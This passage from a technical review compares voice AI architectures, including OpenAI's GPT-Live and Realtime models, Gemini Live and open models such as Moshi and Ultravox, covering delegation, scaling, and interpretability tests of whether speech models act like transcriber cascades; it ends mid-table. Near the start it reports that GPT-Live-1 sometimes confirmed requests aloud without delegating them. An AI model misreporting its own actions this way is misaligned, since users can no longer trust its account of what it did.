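OpenAI is clearest about the frontier model's input in the API, where it describes the model as a text model. In the company's sample program, the voice session passes the conversation's context as text to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an instruction to answer in two short spoken sentences. The program then adds the written answer to the voice session. Codex never receives the user's voice. The same is probably true of delegated requests in ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not said so. It also has not disclosed whether the voice model ever describes the user's tone in its request, or how freely it rewords the answer. If it rewords freely, it could soften a warning about ibuprofen that the text model gave plainly.

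The voice model can also fail to delegate when it should. Diario TI reports that some developers found GPT-Live-1 confirming a request aloud without passing it on. The assistant's own account of what it is doing is therefore poor evidence that it has delegated anything. Tasks that the voice model cannot do alone provide better evidence. OpenAI states that, at launch, the voice models could not run code and had little access to tools. If GPT-Live returned the output of a program, another model must have run it. OpenAI measured the scores in the GPT-Live system card with delegation on, so they describe the pair of models rather than the voice model alone.

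OpenAI published this account in July and August 2026, before it introduced GPT-Live-1.1. Xataka's *ChatGPT ya tenía algunas de las voces más naturales de la IA* describes the October update as a set of adjustments to voices, accents and the phrases spoken while the user waits. Diario TI reports that the new version has the same division between voice model and text model, and that developers can now specify in ordinary language when to delegate. The published account therefore probably still applies in December 2026, though OpenAI may have changed the voice model's internal design without announcing it.

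### Gemini Live

The current model for Gemini Live is Gemini 4 Live. Google's announcement covers the model's speed, voices, test scores and adjustable thinking, but not its architecture.

Documents on earlier models give slightly more detail. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini models as "natively multimodal" in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, its March 2026 model, and says this model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Flash Live takes in audio, images, video and text, and outputs audio and text. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for details of the architecture.

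Google does not define "based on" in the card. It might have trained Gemini 3 Pro further on speech, trained a smaller model to imitate it, or reused only the design. Google DeepMind (2026) also names Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of its three Gemini 3.5 models for live translation and transcription. These models may take in sound the same way as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. However, two of them produce only text and so provide no evidence about how Gemini Live generates speech.

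Google has disclosed more about the general design of Gemini 2.5, the model family that Gemini Live used a year ago. These models are sparse mixtures of experts, which means that they use only some of their parameters for each token and learn during training which ones to use. Google built them to accept text, images and audio as input. These disclosures do not explain how the voice version produced speech, and Gemini Live has changed models several times since then.

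It is also unclear whether Gemini Live is full-duplex in the strict sense. Google's developer page *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview* describes an interface that "processes continuous streams of audio, video, or text", but this may describe only the connection, since audio can stream continuously to a server where a detector then divides it into turns. The conference organiser AI Engineer calls Gemini 3.1 Flash Live full-duplex in its write-up of an April 2026 talk by a Google employee, but that word can also cover systems with a separate detector, such as Freeze-Omni.

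Two features of Gemini 4 Live offer some evidence about its architecture but do not settle it. Developers can enable a function that lets the model watch a camera feed and start talking when the scene changes, so it can speak without waiting for a user's turn to end. Google does not disclose whether the same mechanism controls ordinary conversation. The model can also acknowledge a request at once and use tools while the conversation continues. To a user this looks like GPT-Live's delegation, but Google has not disclosed whether a second model carries out the request. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented the previous generation as two models, one of them named for its longer thinking, while Gemini 4 Live offers thinking levels as a setting.

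Response speed is also a poor guide to architecture. Gemini 4 Live starts to answer much sooner than its predecessor, which could be due to a full-duplex design, but could also be due to a smaller model, faster hardware or an end-of-turn detector that waits for a shorter pause.

### What token counts suggest

For billing, OpenAI's Realtime API counts one token per 100 milliseconds of the user's speech and one per 50 milliseconds of the assistant's, or 10 and 20 tokens per second. These rates look like measurements of how the model represents audio internally.

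If the model processes these units, it represents incoming and outgoing speech differently, whereas Moshi uses the same codec and the same 100 tokens per second for both. If each input unit were a single token from a codebook the size of Mimi's, the model would receive only 10 × 11 = 110 bits for each second of the user's voice. That is a tenth of what Moshi receives, and it would leave hardly any room for tone or accent. The units would more likely be continuous vectors, as in Qwen2.5-Omni, or bundles of several tokens.

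However, a billed token need not be a unit inside the model. Kyutai could bill Moshi by the frame and report 12.5 tokens per second for each speaker, although the model handles eight times as many. OpenAI has commercial reasons to choose convenient rates. GPT-Realtime-2 costs $32 per million audio tokens of input and $64 per million of output. A minute of the user's speech is 600 tokens and costs about 2 cents when the model first processes it, while a minute of the model's speech is 1,200 tokens and costs about 8 cents. OpenAI could produce the same fourfold difference by counting tokens at the same rate for both and charging four times as much per output token. OpenAI also warns that its counts include special tokens as well as the content of a message.

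GPT-Realtime-2's token counts give separate totals for the text and audio in a response, and in OpenAI's worked example both become part of the input for the next turn. This suggests that the model's context contains its earlier replies as both text and audio. The counts do not show whether the model generates the text before the audio, which one would need to know before applying a finding about Moshi's text stream. They are also not evidence about Advanced Voice Mode unless its model encodes sound in the same way as GPT-Realtime-2.

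GPT-Live provides even less evidence, because OpenAI bills it by time. Its API does report what fraction of the context window a session has used. A tester could play silence and then speech, and compare how fast the fraction rises. A steady rise during silence would support the idea that the model stores something for every frame. However, the tester could not convert the fraction into a number of tokens without knowing the size of the window, and compaction would disturb the measurement.

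### What transcripts suggest

In a cascade, the language model works from a transcript. In the Realtime API, a different model produces the transcript of the user's speech, which is optional and priced separately. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* likewise describes transcription as something developers enable for a session. Both arrangements suggest that the voice model works directly from sound, as the companies state.

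The separate transcript alone is weak evidence against a cascade, because a cascade could also use one transcript internally and give developers another. Mismatches between the transcript and the reply are more informative. OpenAI suggests in a developer guide that the Realtime model itself transcribe the user, partly because this reduces such mismatches. If the separate transcript contains the wrong blood-pressure drug but the spoken answer concerns the right one, and nothing else in the conversation reveals which drug the user meant, the answer cannot have come from that transcript. A tester could collect many such cases by using unusual drug names.

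Even a clear result would not establish what happens inside the voice model. Its middle layers might convert the user's speech into something like written words, which the model then uses to reason. A separate transcript cannot confirm or rule out this possibility.

OpenAI describes GPT-Live-1 differently, as a model that "natively provides ASR [automatic speech recognition] transcripts and response text". Read literally, this means that the voice model itself transcribes the user's speech, unlike Moshi, which generates text only for its own speech. But "natively" may mean only that the API includes transcripts without extra setup. Uberti and Malkani mention partial transcripts but don't say which model produces them.

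### Which open models are most similar

GPT-4o voice most resembles the turn-based open models, such as Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Like them, it generated speech from a model that took in sound, and it relied on a separate detector for timing. It is harder to tell which of the two it resembles more. OpenAI's description of one network for all inputs and outputs sounds closer to Kimi-Audio, where text and speech come from the same shared layers. But Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker and Talker were also trained together, and a company could reasonably describe such a pair as one network. GPT-Realtime-2 belongs in the same group, probably with unvoiced reasoning added.

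GPT-Live's voice layer most closely resembles Moshi and its descendants, including PersonaPlex. In each system, a single model continuously processes input and produces output, without a detector that determines when speech may start. Moshi is therefore the natural place to look for turn-taking mechanisms that GPT-Live might share. But the resemblance is in how the systems operate, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-Live uses parallel streams of audio tokens, a text stream or a second network like Moshi's Depth Transformer.

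None of these open models has a counterpart to the text model that GPT-Live's voice model delegates to. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, names Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker and Talker as a precedent, but they divide the work differently. The Thinker writes everything that the Talker speaks, and the Talker depends on that particular Thinker. GPT-Live's voice model can answer on its own, and developers can replace the text model behind it with one from another company. The article's other precedent, TML-Interaction-Small from Thinking Machines Lab, is closer because it pairs a model for live interaction with a separate one that reasons in the background. Research on text models is more relevant to GPT-Live's delegated answers than research on Moshi.

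Gemini Live cannot yet be matched with either group, because Google has not disclosed what determines when it speaks.

| System | Disclosed | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice (Advanced Voice Mode, from 2024) | One autoregressive network for text, images and audio; separate turn detector based on silence | The part that produces speech has access to details of the user's voice | Size; how it encodes sound; whether it writes text while speaking; whether it started from a text model |
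| GPT-Realtime-2 (API, May 2026) | Turn-based speech-to-speech model; five reasoning levels; separate model for optional user transcripts | Reasoning that it does not voice; different encodings for incoming and outgoing speech | Relation to GPT-5; form and timing of its reasoning; what a billed audio token corresponds to |
| GPT-Live (ChatGPT, from July 2026) | Full-duplex voice model; no turn detector in the audio path; state kept throughout a session; delegation to a separate model | Computation continues during silence; in ChatGPT, the second model receives only text | Size; how it encodes sound; which model writes the transcripts; what compaction keeps; how closely it repeats delegated answers |
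| Gemini Live (Gemini 4 Live, from December 2026) | Adjustable thinking; tool use in parallel with conversation; for the March 2026 model, audio input and output and a basis in Gemini 3 Pro | Works directly from sound, without needing a transcript | Whether a separate detector controls turns; whether a second model does the thinking; how it generates speech |

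## Differences in scale and training data

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, or weights. Moshi, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio all have text backbones of about seven billion parameters (7B), but their developers trained them on different amounts and kinds of audio. The table compares them with SODA, a family of open models from *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models with Interleaved Semantic, Acoustic, and Text* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026).

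| Model | Text backbone | Audio in pre-training | Kinds of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (2024) | Helium, 7B | 7 million hours | Mostly English speech; then 2,000 hours of phone calls and 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 300 billion tokens of audio data, plus 100 billion of video with sound | No breakdown |
| Kimi-Audio (2025) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 13 million hours | Audiobooks, podcasts, interviews, music, background sound; synthetic conversations in fine-tuning |
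| SODA (2026) | None; largest model 4B | About 305,000 hours | English speech from two public collections |

Other recent releases report larger amounts of training data in less detail. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) used hundreds of millions of hours of podcasts, audiobooks, news, interviews and conference recordings. *ConvexLLM* (2026) reports that MiniCPM-o 4.5's developers give only "millions of hours".

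Token totals are a poor measure of how much audio a model was trained on. At Kimi-Audio's 12.5 audio tokens per second, 13 million hours come to the 585 billion tokens Moonshot AI reports. Manakul and colleagues reached a similar total for SODA, 500 billion, with about a fortieth of the audio, because SODA uses 100 tokens per second and they went through their recordings about four times. If each of Qwen2.5-Omni's 300 billion tokens covers 40 milliseconds, they represent about 3.3 million hours, or less if Alibaba's total includes text.

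Training hours can also mislead, because they leave out the audio used to train reused components. Alibaba and Moonshot AI reused Whisper's encoder, which OpenAI had trained on 5 million hours. ConvexLLM uses the same encoder with a newer text backbone, Qwen3.5. Its developers added at most 271,000 hours of audio, yet it scored higher than Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio on VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants.

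### Real and synthetic conversation

Very little of this audio is of people talking to an assistant. Kyutai's *moshika pytorch bf16*, the download page for one version of Moshi, lists 2,000 hours of phone calls, less than 0.03% of the main collection. Kyutai used these calls to train the model to handle two speakers at once. To turn the model into an assistant, Kyutai recorded 170 hours of conversation, trained a speech synthesiser on the recordings, and used the synthesiser to generate 20,000 hours of dialogue between Moshi and a user.

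Moonshot AI synthesised both sides of the conversations it used to train Kimi-Audio. Language models wrote the users' questions, and a synthesiser read them in voices drawn from a set of more than 125,000. The assistant always replied in the voice of one actor. According to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, fine-tuning used about 300,000 hours of data, of which the listed speech recognition datasets make up about 291,000 hours and the emotion recognition datasets about 51 hours. If Kimi-Audio handles a worried speaker badly, one possible cause is a shortage of suitable recordings, and another developer may not have had that shortage.

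OpenAI does not state GPT-Live's size or how many hours of audio it was trained on. The model's system card lists three categories of training data: information "publicly available on the internet", information obtained through partnerships, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI introduces the list with "Like OpenAI's other models", and none of the categories is specific to audio.

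OpenAI has recordings of real conversations with ChatGPT Voice, from users who agreed to share them, and it used some to test GPT-Live. The card's third category of training data is broad enough to include such recordings, but the card does not state whether OpenAI trained on them. If it did, GPT-Live learned partly from real conversations between people and an assistant, which Kyutai and Moonshot AI had to simulate. A behavior that Moshi learned from synthetic dialogue would then be weak evidence about GPT-Live.

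### What changes with scale

Researchers study scale by training models of different sizes and measuring how performance changes. Training computation is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

The first such study, *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024), found that speech models improve much more slowly than text models as computation increases. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on speech alone and compared them with text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In both groups, scores on language tests grew as a power of computation, *C*^γ, until they began to level off. On a test of grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021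 for speech. With ten times the computation, a text model's score rises by about 16%. For the same improvement, a speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or nearly 1,400 times the computation. The corresponding factors on two tests of story understanding were about 36 and 500.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers rarely train voice assistants without text. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, started from text models and trained them on sequences that switch between text and speech. A sequence might contain "the cat" as text, the next few words as speech tokens, and "the mat" as text. They trained several dozen models and found that performance improved much faster with computation than in speech-only models. At their second-largest compute budget, the best choice was a 7-billion-parameter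 model trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Cuervo and Marxer's results would have implied a 463-million-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens.

The improvement comes partly from the original text model, whose training computation is left out of the calculation. One headline comparison also overstates the new method's advantage. Maimon and colleagues' final 7B model scored 66.7% on spoken stories after training on 15 billion tokens, while Moshi scored 60.8% after training on 720 billion. But the test used a synthetic voice that was also in the new model's training data. With several other voices, the model scored 60.3%, slightly below the 62.8% of SpiritLM, an older interleaved model that had used about ten times the computation. The new model is still efficient, but these results do not establish that it understands speech better than Moshi.

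Manakul and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They trained 64 models from scratch, with 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters, on text and on audio tokens from Mimi, Moshi's codec. For each of seven compute budgets *C*, they looked for the model size with the lowest prediction error. The best model size grew as *C*^0.367 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.579, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.3 times larger and is trained on about 3.8 times as many tokens.

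The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A model that starts from a text model already has much of the language knowledge that a model trained from scratch must learn. Mimi's tokens also carry acoustic detail that Maimon and colleagues' tokens largely omit, so each Mimi token contains less information about language. Outsiders would therefore need to know how a closed model started and how it represents sound, as well as its hours of training audio, before they could use either rule to work out its size.

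The released SODA models show more directly which abilities improve with size, because all four had the same 500 billion training tokens:

| Test | 135M | 600M | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in transcribing speech | 28.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 28.7% | 35.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% |
| Telling spoken words from invented ones (sWUGGY) | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
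| Acoustic understanding (Salmon) | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

Transcription and text knowledge improve greatly with scale, so an open model's mishearing of ordinary words or ignorance of a fact is poor evidence about a much larger closed model. Acoustic understanding hardly changes. Manakul and colleagues conclude that the audio tokens or the training data limit it, not model size. Their conclusion is supported by results from another family, Llama-Mimi, whose 1.3B model scored 73.6% on the same test and whose 8B model scored 73.2%. Larger size alone is therefore not a reason to assume that a closed model overcomes an open model's acoustic weaknesses, though better recordings or a different way of encoding sound might allow it to. This evidence is limited to one benchmark and to models much smaller than the largest text models.

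A model's starting point also has lasting effects. At 1.7B parameters, a version of SODA that began from a Qwen3 text model had a transcription error rate of 17.3%, compared with 7.0% for the version trained from scratch. But it scored higher on text knowledge (47.1% against 44.5% on HellaSwag), and the version trained from scratch never caught up. The two were about equal in acoustic understanding. Outsiders cannot tell which of these patterns to expect in GPT-4o and GPT-Live without knowing how their training started.

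### The gap between understanding speech and text

When developers adapt a text model to speech, it usually answers spoken questions less well than the original answered the same questions in writing. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, measured this loss on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. The average scores for three open models show that it can arise in different ways:

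| Model | Original text model, written questions | Speech model, written questions | Speech model, spoken questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.4% | 69.2% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 83.5% | 69.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.6% | 78.4% | 76.7% |

Qwen2-Audio kept nearly all of its ability with text but could use little of it when questions were spoken. Most of GLM-4-Voice's loss also appeared with written questions, so its adaptation to speech had damaged the underlying language model. Qwen2.5-Omni lost only about 5 points overall. (Cuervo and colleagues print its gap on one of the six tests as −9.8, but their other figures require +9.8.) A cascade of Whisper and the 7B Qwen2.5 text model still did better, with 79.4%.

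Cuervo and colleagues call the two problems forgetting and misalignment. Let *Q* be the original text model's probabilities for the next word, and *P* the adapted model's. Both problems are then distances between probability distributions, which the study measures with a standard quantity called KL divergence:

- forgetting = distance between *Q*(next word | text) and *P*(next word | text)
- misalignment = distance between *P*(next word | text) and *P*(next word | the same content with speech in it)

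Cuervo and colleagues adapted a 3B text model to speech many times, varying the data, the amount of training and the objective. Misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in the speech scores of models trained on natural recordings. More training on these recordings made misalignment worse when the model had the usual objective of predicting the next word of a transcript. The largest public speech collections cover far fewer subjects than text from the web, and the model drifted toward that narrower material.

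Distillation, a different training objective, reversed the trend. The adapted model receives speech and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gives for the equivalent text. Cuervo and colleagues trained 3B and 7B models this way on about 142,000 hours of natural speech, then added a little synthetic speech on the subjects where misalignment was greatest. The average gaps fell to 4.6 and 6.2 points, similar to Qwen2.5-Omni's, with less than a tenth of the speech data. A large gap in an open model may therefore reflect how its developers trained it more than how much audio they had.

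Every adapted model in the comparison, including those built on Llama, GLM and Qwen, had some gap, so a closed model that started from text probably had one to overcome too. The size of that gap can't be inferred from open models, since it ranged from 5 to 26 points among those released within about a year of one another. It is harder to predict whether natively trained models have a gap, because they have no earlier text model to forget. They could still have difficulty with speech itself. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) cites research that attributes the gap to speech sequences being longer than text and having their meaning spread more thinly. Every model that takes in sound has to process such sequences.

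Measuring the gap between written and spoken performance in a closed product requires testing the same model both ways. Comparing ChatGPT Voice with a typed chat does not do this.

### How strong the closed voice models are

In a part of its system card about GPT-Live operating without delegation, OpenAI describes both voice models as "less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking across several intelligence evaluations". This contradicts the assumption people often make that the voice in ChatGPT is as capable as OpenAI's best text model. If it were, findings from 7B open models would have little bearing on it. The system card does not name the evaluations or give the scores, so the voice models could be slightly weaker or much weaker.

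Advanced Voice Mode provides a clearer figure because it answered without delegating. It scored 45.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions on which guessing gives about 25%. GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at its highest reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, which reports OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5 Thinking contributed to that score, so the 39-point increase does not measure improvement in the voice model.

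The gap is even wider on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, where Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%, the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 31.6% and GPT-Live-1 75.2%. These scores mostly reflect the ability to carry out long searches. Even the difference between the two GPT-Live versions is hard to attribute to any one cause, because they delegated to text models of different strength.

OpenAI's test of telephone support for telecoms customers comes closer to separating the effect of the voice model from that of the text model behind it. Advanced Voice Mode completed about 30% of the tasks, while GPT-Live-1 completed about 37% on its Instant setting and about 65% on High. If OpenAI uses the same voice model for both settings, the 28-point difference comes from the text model and the time it has to think. With a fast text model behind it, the new voice model was only about 7 points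 ahead of Advanced Voice Mode.

OpenAI also has reason to keep the voice model small for speed. A smaller model can more easily meet the deadlines of full-duplex conversation, such as Moshi's 80 milliseconds per step, and lets the same hardware serve more conversations. However, these benefits depend on computation per step and only indirectly on size, since a mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still need little computation for each token.

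This evidence makes it reasonable to treat the unaided voice models as closer to open models in reasoning and knowledge than people might expect from the ChatGPT name. The evidence is strongest for Advanced Voice Mode, which had a measured score and no help. For GPT-Live, it consists of OpenAI's brief comparison and the telecoms test. The conclusion does not extend to recognising speech or sounding natural, where OpenAI may be far ahead.

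None of these scores shows how large the voice models are. A large model can do badly on GPQA if it has to answer without first working through the problem. Spoken tests add further difficulty because formulas are hard to follow by ear. A small model can do well if its developers trained it on a larger model's answers. Size doesn't reliably predict performance even among open models trained with the same speech recipe. Maimon and colleagues found that one built on a 0.5B Qwen2.5 outperformed others built on text models of 1.3B and 1.7B.

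Swapping the text model through the API would better test the voice model's strength. A researcher could put the same spoken questions to several open models and to GPT-Live-1 paired with a very weak text model. Correct answers that the weak text model could not have supplied would have to come from the voice model. The researcher could count these answers to compare GPT-Live-1 with the open models in knowledge and reasoning, but could not infer how many parameters it has.

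## Whether speech models behave like a transcriber followed by a text model

A cascade has to answer from a transcript. A speech language model receives the sound itself, but it might still extract the words and answer from them alone. It would then work like a cascade inside one network, and much of what researchers know about text models would apply to it. Billa (February 2026) tested this idea in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* on three open-weight models (Fixie.ai's Ultravox, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal) and one closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four took in speech and answered in text.

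### When a transcript is enough

Let *A* be a recording, *T* the transcript that a speech recogniser makes of it, and *Y* the correct answer to a question about it. The mutual information *I*(*A*;*Y*) measures, in bits, how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. Billa defines the acoustic surplus as

Δ*I* = *I*(*A*;*Y*) − *I*(*T*;*Y*)

Suppose a pharmacy's system has to identify the drug a caller names. A correct transcript contains the name, so the recording adds nothing and the surplus is zero. Now suppose the system has to determine whether the caller is worried. If half of all callers are worried, the transcript gives no information about which ones, and the voice always reveals it, then *I*(*A*;*Y*) is 1 bit, *I*(*T*;*Y*) is 0, and the surplus is 1 bit.

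The recogniser computes *T* from *A*, so the recording contains all the information in the transcript. Therefore *I*(*A*;*Y*) = *I*(*T*;*Y*) + *I*(*A*;*Y* | *T*), and the surplus is *I*(*A*;*Y* | *T*), the information the recording gives about *Y* once the transcript is known.

The cascade equivalence hypothesis is that, when the surplus is close to zero, a speech language model and a cascade with the same text model will give the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers. Billa presents this as a necessary consequence for any model that recovers the transcript, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which describes what information is available, not what a model does with it. The hypothesis needs testing because the same text model might respond differently to a written word and to a vector that stands for the spoken one.

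Billa used four tests in which the transcript should be enough: AG News (choosing a news item's topic from four options), SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive or negative), CommonsenseQA (answering commonsense questions with five options) and TriviaQA (answering open factual questions). A speech synthesiser read these in six voices. The other two tests used original television sound, and the answers should depend partly on tone. In MELD, the model has to identify which of seven emotions a line from *Friends* expresses, and in MUStARD it has to detect sarcasm.

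MELD may not be a good example of a test that needs tone. *AHELM* (2025) compared 14 audio models with three cascades. The cascades did best on MELD but ranked in the lower half on MUStARD. *AHELM* concluded that the words in MELD often reveal the emotion.

### Measuring agreement with a matched cascade

If a speech model and a cascade use different text models, they may disagree only because the text models reason differently. Billa avoids this with matched-backbone testing, which builds the cascade from Whisper and the same text model that the speech model contains (Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox). Any remaining disagreement should then come from how the speech model handles sound.

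To measure agreement, Billa used Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for answers that match by chance. The following counts are invented. They show how a speech model and a cascade might classify the same 100 film reviews:

| Invented example | Cascade: positive | Cascade: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model: positive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Speech model: negative | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

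The two systems agree on 45 + 40 = 85 reviews, so the observed agreement is *p*ₒ = 0.85. If they chose at random, but as often positive and negative as in the table, they would agree on a share *p*ₑ = 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. But κ does not correct for the agreement that arises because two good systems are often both right. If each system gets 85% of an evenly split two-way test right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the items, which gives κ = 0.49. On a four-way test such as AG News, the same assumptions give about 0.64.

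Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade far more than that, with a κ of 0.93 on AG News, 0.78 on CommonsenseQA and 0.75 on SST-2. Two cascades with the same text model, one using a large version of Whisper and the other a small one, agreed with each other at 0.93 to 0.98 across these tests, which is a practical ceiling.

Matching the text model made a clear difference. When Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, κ was only 0.65, and the cascade answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for Ultravox. Billa found no significant difference in error rates between Ultravox and the Llama cascade, so most of the nine-point gap with the Qwen cascade probably came from Llama rather than from how Ultravox handles sound.

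How Fixie.ai trained Ultravox explains much of this agreement. According to its *Model Card for Ultravox*, the company kept the text model frozen and trained only the parts that feed sound into it. It used distillation to train Ultravox to respond to speech as Llama responds to text, which is close to the definition of cascade equivalence. Ultravox's high κ shows that this training worked, but it is weak evidence that a model trained differently, such as GPT-4o, would behave the same way.

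### A mismatch in the Qwen2-Audio comparison

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with κ ranging from 0.54 on SST-2 to 0.85 on AG News. Two unrelated systems of similar accuracy would agree almost as much as Qwen2-Audio and its cascade did on SST-2. Billa concluded that the model's processing of sentiment is architecturally distinct from a cascade's.

This conclusion depends on Billa having paired Qwen2-Audio with the text model it was built on, which probably did not happen. Billa used Qwen2-7B, which *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) also names as the text backbone. But *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the developers' own account, names the older Qwen-7B. The number of layers and the size of the activations also point to the older model. Billa recorded activations from Qwen2-Audio up to layer 31, counting from 0, with about 4,096 numbers in each. Qwen-7B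 has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to *Qwen-Audio* (2023). *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 28 layers and 3,584 numbers for Qwen2-7B.

If Qwen2-Audio contains Qwen-7B, its "matched" cascade used a different text model, which may have caused some of the disagreement. This would also explain why the supposed match barely helped. On SST-2, it lowered κ from 0.62 to 0.54. Qwen2-Audio may still differ from a true matched cascade, since Cuervo and colleagues found that it could use little of its text ability when questions were spoken. But Billa's comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from how Qwen2-Audio processes sound.

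### Shared wrong answers

Systems that reason the same way should make the same mistakes. When Ultravox and its matched cascade were both wrong on AG News, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The figure was 85% on CommonsenseQA and 68% on MELD. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, 25% and 17%, respectively.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because almost any model will tend to give certain wrong answers. For example, both systems classified "Cisco & Microsoft Partner for CRM" as business when the correct label was science and technology, and many text models would probably do the same. Cascades that use a different text model are a better comparison, and Billa found consistently less overlap with them than in the matched pairs.

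On AG News, 81% of the errors shared by Ultravox and the cascade occurred even though the words had been transcribed correctly, so these probably came from Llama's reasoning. In other cases, both systems misheard the speech. For example, both heard "mountie" as "Amante", missed the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York City instead of Toronto. They may have misheard in the same way because the cascade used Whisper and Ultravox's encoder was fine-tuned from a Whisper encoder. A closed model with its own encoder might make the same reasoning errors as a text model but not mishear the same words as Whisper.

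### Reading words in the middle layers

Billa looked inside two of the open models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with the logit lens. In a standard language model, each layer adds something to the activation it receives: *h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ). After the last layer, the model rescales the result and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens leaves out everything that later layers would add, as *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) sets out:

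LogitLens(*h*ᵢ) = *W* · Norm(*h*ᵢ)

Billa took the highest-scoring token at each position and measured the share of these tokens that appeared anywhere in the correct transcript. In both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, the share stayed below 2% up to layer 16 and then rose. It reached 34% at layer 31 in Ultravox and peaked at 23% at layer 28 in Qwen2-Audio.

The spoken words become partly readable as text, an effect called latent transcription. Billa's abstract overstates this result by describing it as "the literal transcript emerging". Even in Ultravox, two thirds of the tokens were not in the transcript, and common words such as "the" can match by chance. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens showed "the House of Commons in July". A language model's late layers also prepare its prediction of the next word, so some of this text may be a guess at what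 follows.

The low values in early layers are equally hard to interpret. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens is biased towards some vocabulary items until the very end of a network. Billa's probes suggest the lens may have missed something here. A probe trained to recover characters from Qwen2-Audio's activations got about half of them right at layer 0, where the lens showed almost nothing. In Ultravox, the probe recovered 3% at layer 0 and 20% at layer 31. Qwen2-Audio's encoder apparently produces something close to text, while Ultravox's language model does more of the conversion itself. The probe also has limits, since it recovered only 26% of the characters from the last layer of Whisper's encoder, although Whisper transcribes very well.

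Billa then tested whether the readable text was enough to produce Ultravox's answers, by giving the text from layer 31 to a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B with the same instructions:

| Test | Accuracy, Llama with the readable text | Accuracy, Ultravox | κ between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.1% | 86.7% | 0.94 |
| SST-2 | 51.3% | 84.2% | 0.14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 33.1% | 66.9% | 0.25 |
| MELD | 22.4% | 42.1% | 0.15 |

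The second Llama did as well as Ultravox on AG News, because a few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On SST-2 it did no better than guessing, because a lost "not" can reverse a review. Ultravox judged 84% of the reviews correctly, so it must have access to words that the logit lens does not show, perhaps in a form that the output step can't decode. If so, "latent transcription" reasonably describes what the model achieves, but the text a researcher can read is a poor copy of what the model uses.

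### Erasing the text

To find out whether the two models need this text, Billa used LEACE, a method of concept erasure, to remove it from the activations while the models were working. LEACE changes an activation *h* to

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *M*(*h* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average activation and the matrix *M* picks out the directions that predict the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, after this change, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than by always giving the same best guess. Information that only a nonlinear classifier could find may survive.

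Billa erased several concepts, each at nine layers at once. One was the first word of the recording, which took 159 dimensions. Others were the sequence of characters, the count of each character, and the pitch and energy of the voice. As a control, Billa removed 159 random dimensions. The results for Ultravox were as follows:

| Erased (dimensions) | AG News | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | MELD | MUStARD |
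|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| First word (159) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
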